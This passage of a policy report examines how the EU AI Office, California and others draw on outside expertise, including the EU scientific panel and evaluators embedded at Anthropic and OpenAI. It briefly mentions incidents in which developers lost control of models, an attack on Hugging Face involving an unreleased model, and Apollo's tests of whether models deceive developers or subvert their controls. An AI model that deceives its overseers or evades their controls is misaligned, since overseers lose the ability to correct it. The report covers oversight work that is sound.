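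Some of this turnover is to be expected, since staff described their time there to The New York Times as a "tour of duty", which suggests they planned to leave eventually. An institute with 100 technical staff can absorb the loss of a few senior people. Similar departures would do more harm at the AI Office, which may have only one or two specialists in each type of risk, and where an investigation could easily last longer than a specialist's first contract.

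The institute's careers page listed no open technical roles in November. It may have been between recruitment rounds or have reached the size it could afford before the new funding arrives. If "more than 100" means just over 100, its technical staff grew by only about a tenth after August 2025, so growth seems to have slowed for now.

### Whether pay explains the difference

Pay does not fully explain the AI Office's hiring problems, because the UK institute built a technical team of more than 100 people while also paying far less than the companies. In the comparison above, moving from the AI Office to Level 4 at the institute closes only about 4 percent of the gap with the $1 million company offer and about a fifth of the gap with the $300,000 one.

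The AI Office's recruits also count against the simple explanation, since it hired people from Google, the University of Oxford and the UK institute on EU salaries. They presumably wanted to work on the first comprehensive AI law. Since August 2026, the office has also been able to offer recruits the power to make a developer change what it does, which the UK institute can't.

These hires are weak evidence on their own, because a few committed people would probably have joined at almost any salary. They do not show how many others decided not to apply because of the pay. The most useful evidence would be how many candidates turned down an AI Office offer and why, but the Commission does not appear to have published this.

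At least two people moved from the AI Office to the UK institute in 2025, according to public LinkedIn posts that Transformer found. Higher pay is one possible reason, but they also joined a larger technical team in a city with many more AI jobs, and two departures are too few to separate these causes.

Higher pay would probably help the AI Office mainly in competing with other public bodies. An extra $20,000 would not attract someone who insists on a company salary. But it might well sway someone who has already decided to take a public salary and is choosing between Brussels and London, as might the quality of the colleagues and the speed of the offer. A technical allowance like the UK's would help the AI Office compete for people making that choice.

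A pay allowance for technical specialists would not cost the EU much. An extra €40,000 a year for each of 40 specialists would come to €1.6 million a year, before any effect on pensions and insurance. The larger obstacle is legal, because the EU would probably have to change its staff rules and justify paying these specialists more than the lawyers who work beside them.

Faster hiring would cost even less. The Commission could interview strong candidates as soon as they apply, give them a coding or evaluation exercise while they wait for the formal test, and tell them when to expect a decision. These steps would not change the pay scale or the citizenship rule, but they would help with the problem Uuk described of losing people who were already willing to accept the salary.

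## Expertise from outside the supervisory bodies

A small supervisory body can use outside experts for skills its own staff lack. The European Commission has appointed a panel of 60 scientists and a chief scientific adviser and has put evaluation work out to tender, while California has set aside money for consultants. Since autumn 2026, outside evaluators have also been working inside AI companies, under agreements with the companies rather than with any government.

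| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the experts | What they may see | To whom they report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU scientific panel | The Commission, for tasks the AI Office requests | The Commission, after an open call | Company documents only through the AI Office | The AI Office and national authorities |
| Chief scientific adviser | The Commission | The Commission | Presumably what the AI Office sees | The AI Office |
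| EU evaluation contractors | The Commission | The Commission, by tender | What the Commission shares | The AI Office |
| California's consultants | The General Fund | The agency that hires them | What that agency may share | That agency, or a court |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models | Anthropic chose METR | Nearly what Anthropic's own risk team sees | The public, after redactions |
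| Assessors at OpenAI | Terms vary; Transluce takes no payment | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and employees | Mostly the public, after redactions |

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Commission announced the panel's members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed in September 2025, so the selection took more than eight months. Members serve for two years and can be reappointed.

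The panel can include people the AI Office could not hire. The office's contract staff must be EU citizens, but up to a fifth of the panel may come from outside the EU and the three other countries in its single market. Eleven of the 60 members do, according to the European Commission's list, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Miles Brundage, an American who used to work at OpenAI. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) invited experts on each of the main systemic risks and on measuring training compute, a subject California has given to one manager.

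#### Alerts and evidence

The panel's main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert". It can do so if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a majority of members (31 of 60) must agree. The office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the matter.

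Members cannot themselves demand evidence from a developer. The member who leads a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the Commission to request documents if at least 20 members agree, but the AI Office may refuse. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read what the developer sends. If an alert relied on such documents, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would not have read them. The procedure protects trade secrets, but it works better for risks visible in public evidence than for those visible only in a company's records.

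#### Time, pay and conflicts of interest

The Commission did not specify how many hours members must give. It expects them to attend meetings systematically, prepare for them and comment on documents. It pays only rapporteurs and contributors, and only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. Other members get only travel expenses, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative are not paid for it.

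If each member gave two days a month, the panel would supply 1,440 days a year, about as much as seven full-time employees. This would usefully add to the safety unit's 21 or more technical staff. But national authorities may also call on the panel, and the AI Office has to help run it. The Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, check members for conflicts of interest and handle their requests.

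Members may not work for a developer during their term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, but former employees can serve. Members must declare relevant jobs and research funding from the previous five years, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

Marius Hobbhahn, a panel member, runs Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers. In November Apollo agreed to work inside OpenAI. The agreement is with Apollo, not with Hobbhahn personally, so it is unclear whether the ban covers it. The Commission can keep him off tasks that involve OpenAI, since it must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work. Excluding everyone with such ties from the panel would remove some of the people who know the developers' tests best.

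The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which developers lost control of models and whether people can still monitor what models do. The Commission does not appear to have announced any alert. That is weak evidence about how useful the panel is, because the panel is only six months old and the AI Office was already asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents.

### The scientific adviser and hired experts

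Alessandro Abate, the chief scientific adviser, specialises in formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a system behaves as specified. He is well placed to decide which questions the office should put to outsiders and to judge their answers, but he can't cover virology and hacking as well. He is also one of the panel's 60 members. The rules allow this because members must be independent of developers, not of the office, but it makes the panel's advice slightly less independent of the office.

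For most subjects, the office can use contractors. In 2025 the Commission published a tender for technical assistance on AI safety, worth about €9.08 million. It had six parts:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider risks to society
- software for evaluating AI agents

At an assumed €150 an hour, the money would buy about 60,000 hours. That is as much time as the safety unit's technical staff have for filings in three and a half years, by the workload estimate above. But the tender pays largely for modelling risks and building tests, and someone still has to run those tests on each new model and interpret the results.

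The Commission can also appoint outside experts, including panel members, to evaluate a model on its behalf. These experts would have legal backing, so a developer could not simply refuse them access the way Anthropic could in spring 2026.

California's consultants are in a weaker position because they can see only what the agency that hires them can see. The two agencies with money for consultants, the Departments of Technology and Justice, do not receive the developers' confidential summaries. The Office of Emergency Services receives them, but SB 53's need-to-know rule could make it awkward to show them to a contractor. An expert witness in the attorney general's suit against OpenAI might see far more, since a court can order a company to hand over documents.

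### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators employee-like access, and compared this to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, that it had begun doing so with METR. Six METR staff received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They can use almost the same tools and systems as Anthropic's risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require redactions.

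METR's first results came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

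At 40 hours a week, this comes to about 1,100 hours on one question. The AI Office's technical staff could manage only about 15 reviews of that size a year. The workload estimate above assumed 40 hours to check a claim. METR was producing a new measurement, which takes longer than checking a developer's finished one, but its experience still suggests that the 40-hour estimate is too low for the hardest claims.

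#### What METR found in the private report

METR also read the unpublished version of Anthropic's August Risk Report. In the public version, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the unpublished version was less certain. Its central estimate was slightly under two, which Anthropic suspected was too high, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

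METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A state official who read only the public report could not have known how close the company thought it was to that threshold.

#### What Anthropic removed

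METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other ...". METR could freely publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence that were missing, but a supervisor working from the public version has to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

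Redactions were lighter in an earlier exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and apart from exceptions noted in the text, none withheld anything important to the report's conclusions. The subject may explain the difference, since details of how a company speeds up its research are valuable to competitors. The right to publish has improved since June, when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish.

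### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements with four organisations. The table draws on two of those organisations' announcements, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and on the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

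| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; one public report |
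| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce said its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request to see more, though Transluce can publish what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact non-public information from its report, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board gets the full version.

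Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI is not allowed to ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, which could matter as much as a redaction if the company releases the model in the meantime.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Altman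 had promised more than a pilot, although six weeks is a reasonable length for one.

Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the summer's attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. If Transluce found the same behaviour in another such model, it could tell the board committee but not the public.

### Company access compared with legal powers

Embedded evaluators can see things that a supervisor normally learns about late or never. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Supervisors mostly receive documents about finished models, and Europe's research exemption makes it uncertain how far the AI Office's powers reach before a model goes on the market.

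Unlike METR and the OpenAI assessors, the AI Office has the legal power to make companies hand over information. Signatories of the Code of Practice can also redact far less from their Model Reports than Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. If a company refuses a request from METR or the OpenAI assessors, the most they can do is publicize the refusal. California's Office of Emergency Services has neither the AI Office's compelled access nor the assessors' voluntary access.

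The published terms do not appear to give any supervisor the unredacted findings. Anthropic's concern about competitors would not apply to a confidential copy for the AI Office, which already has to protect trade secrets.

### Whether outside experts can replace public staff

The argument for a small public staff starts with the hiring problems described in the previous section. An evaluator who would never accept a one-year contract in Brussels may still join a panel or work for METR. An office can hire a virologist for the two weeks it needs one instead of all year. Outside groups also learn from several companies at once, as METR is doing at Anthropic and OpenAI.

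Private funding for this work may soon far exceed public budgets. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for independent evaluation. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, about 19 times what New York's legislature gave DIGIT. Supervisors could then rely on outside evaluators to check safety claims, much as financial regulators rely on outside auditors to check company accounts, and keep their own staff for enforcement.

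The comparison with accounts fails because financial auditors have agreed standards to check against. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher on AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. If two evaluators disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, a lawyer at the AI Office cannot look up the answer, so someone there has to judge whose method was better.

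Outsourcing reduces the number of such people an office needs. In the workload estimate above, the EU had 176 claims a year, which would take 7,040 hours to check at 40 hours each. If contractors did the checking and a staff specialist spent eight hours on each claim, framing the question and reading the answer, the specialists' work would fall to 1,408 hours, less than the time two people have for filings. But two people cannot know all four systemic risks well. The office would need at least one specialist in each, and two in each to keep going when somebody leaves, so the minimum is nearer eight.

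The AI Office may already have those eight. California's Office of Emergency Services has no technical post for SB 53 and would have trouble even writing a good contract.

#### Independence and the risk of losing access

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the company, and has only the authority that Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside from an audit.

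METR's November reports, published seven weeks after Gyges wrote, count against part of this argument. Despite its closeness to Anthropic, METR published a conclusion that was awkward for the company and disclosed that the company had removed most of the best evidence. But one assessment cannot show that closeness will never keep METR quiet, and there are so few outside evaluators that a supervisor might struggle to find a second opinion from a group with no company ties.

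METR still lacks the legal powers of the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison, whom a bank cannot ask to leave. Anthropic could end METR's access, just as it reportedly withheld its latest model from the UK's AI Security Institute in September. An office that had relied on METR instead of hiring its own experts could lose its source of expertise just when a company had something to hide, and would then need a year or more to recruit.

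Supervisors could make better use of the evaluators while the access lasts. The AI Office could ask Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report, and New York could try to require such reports through its rulemaking power. California would probably need a new law. Each office would then need someone on staff who could follow 1,100 hours of specialists' work and notice what they had missed.
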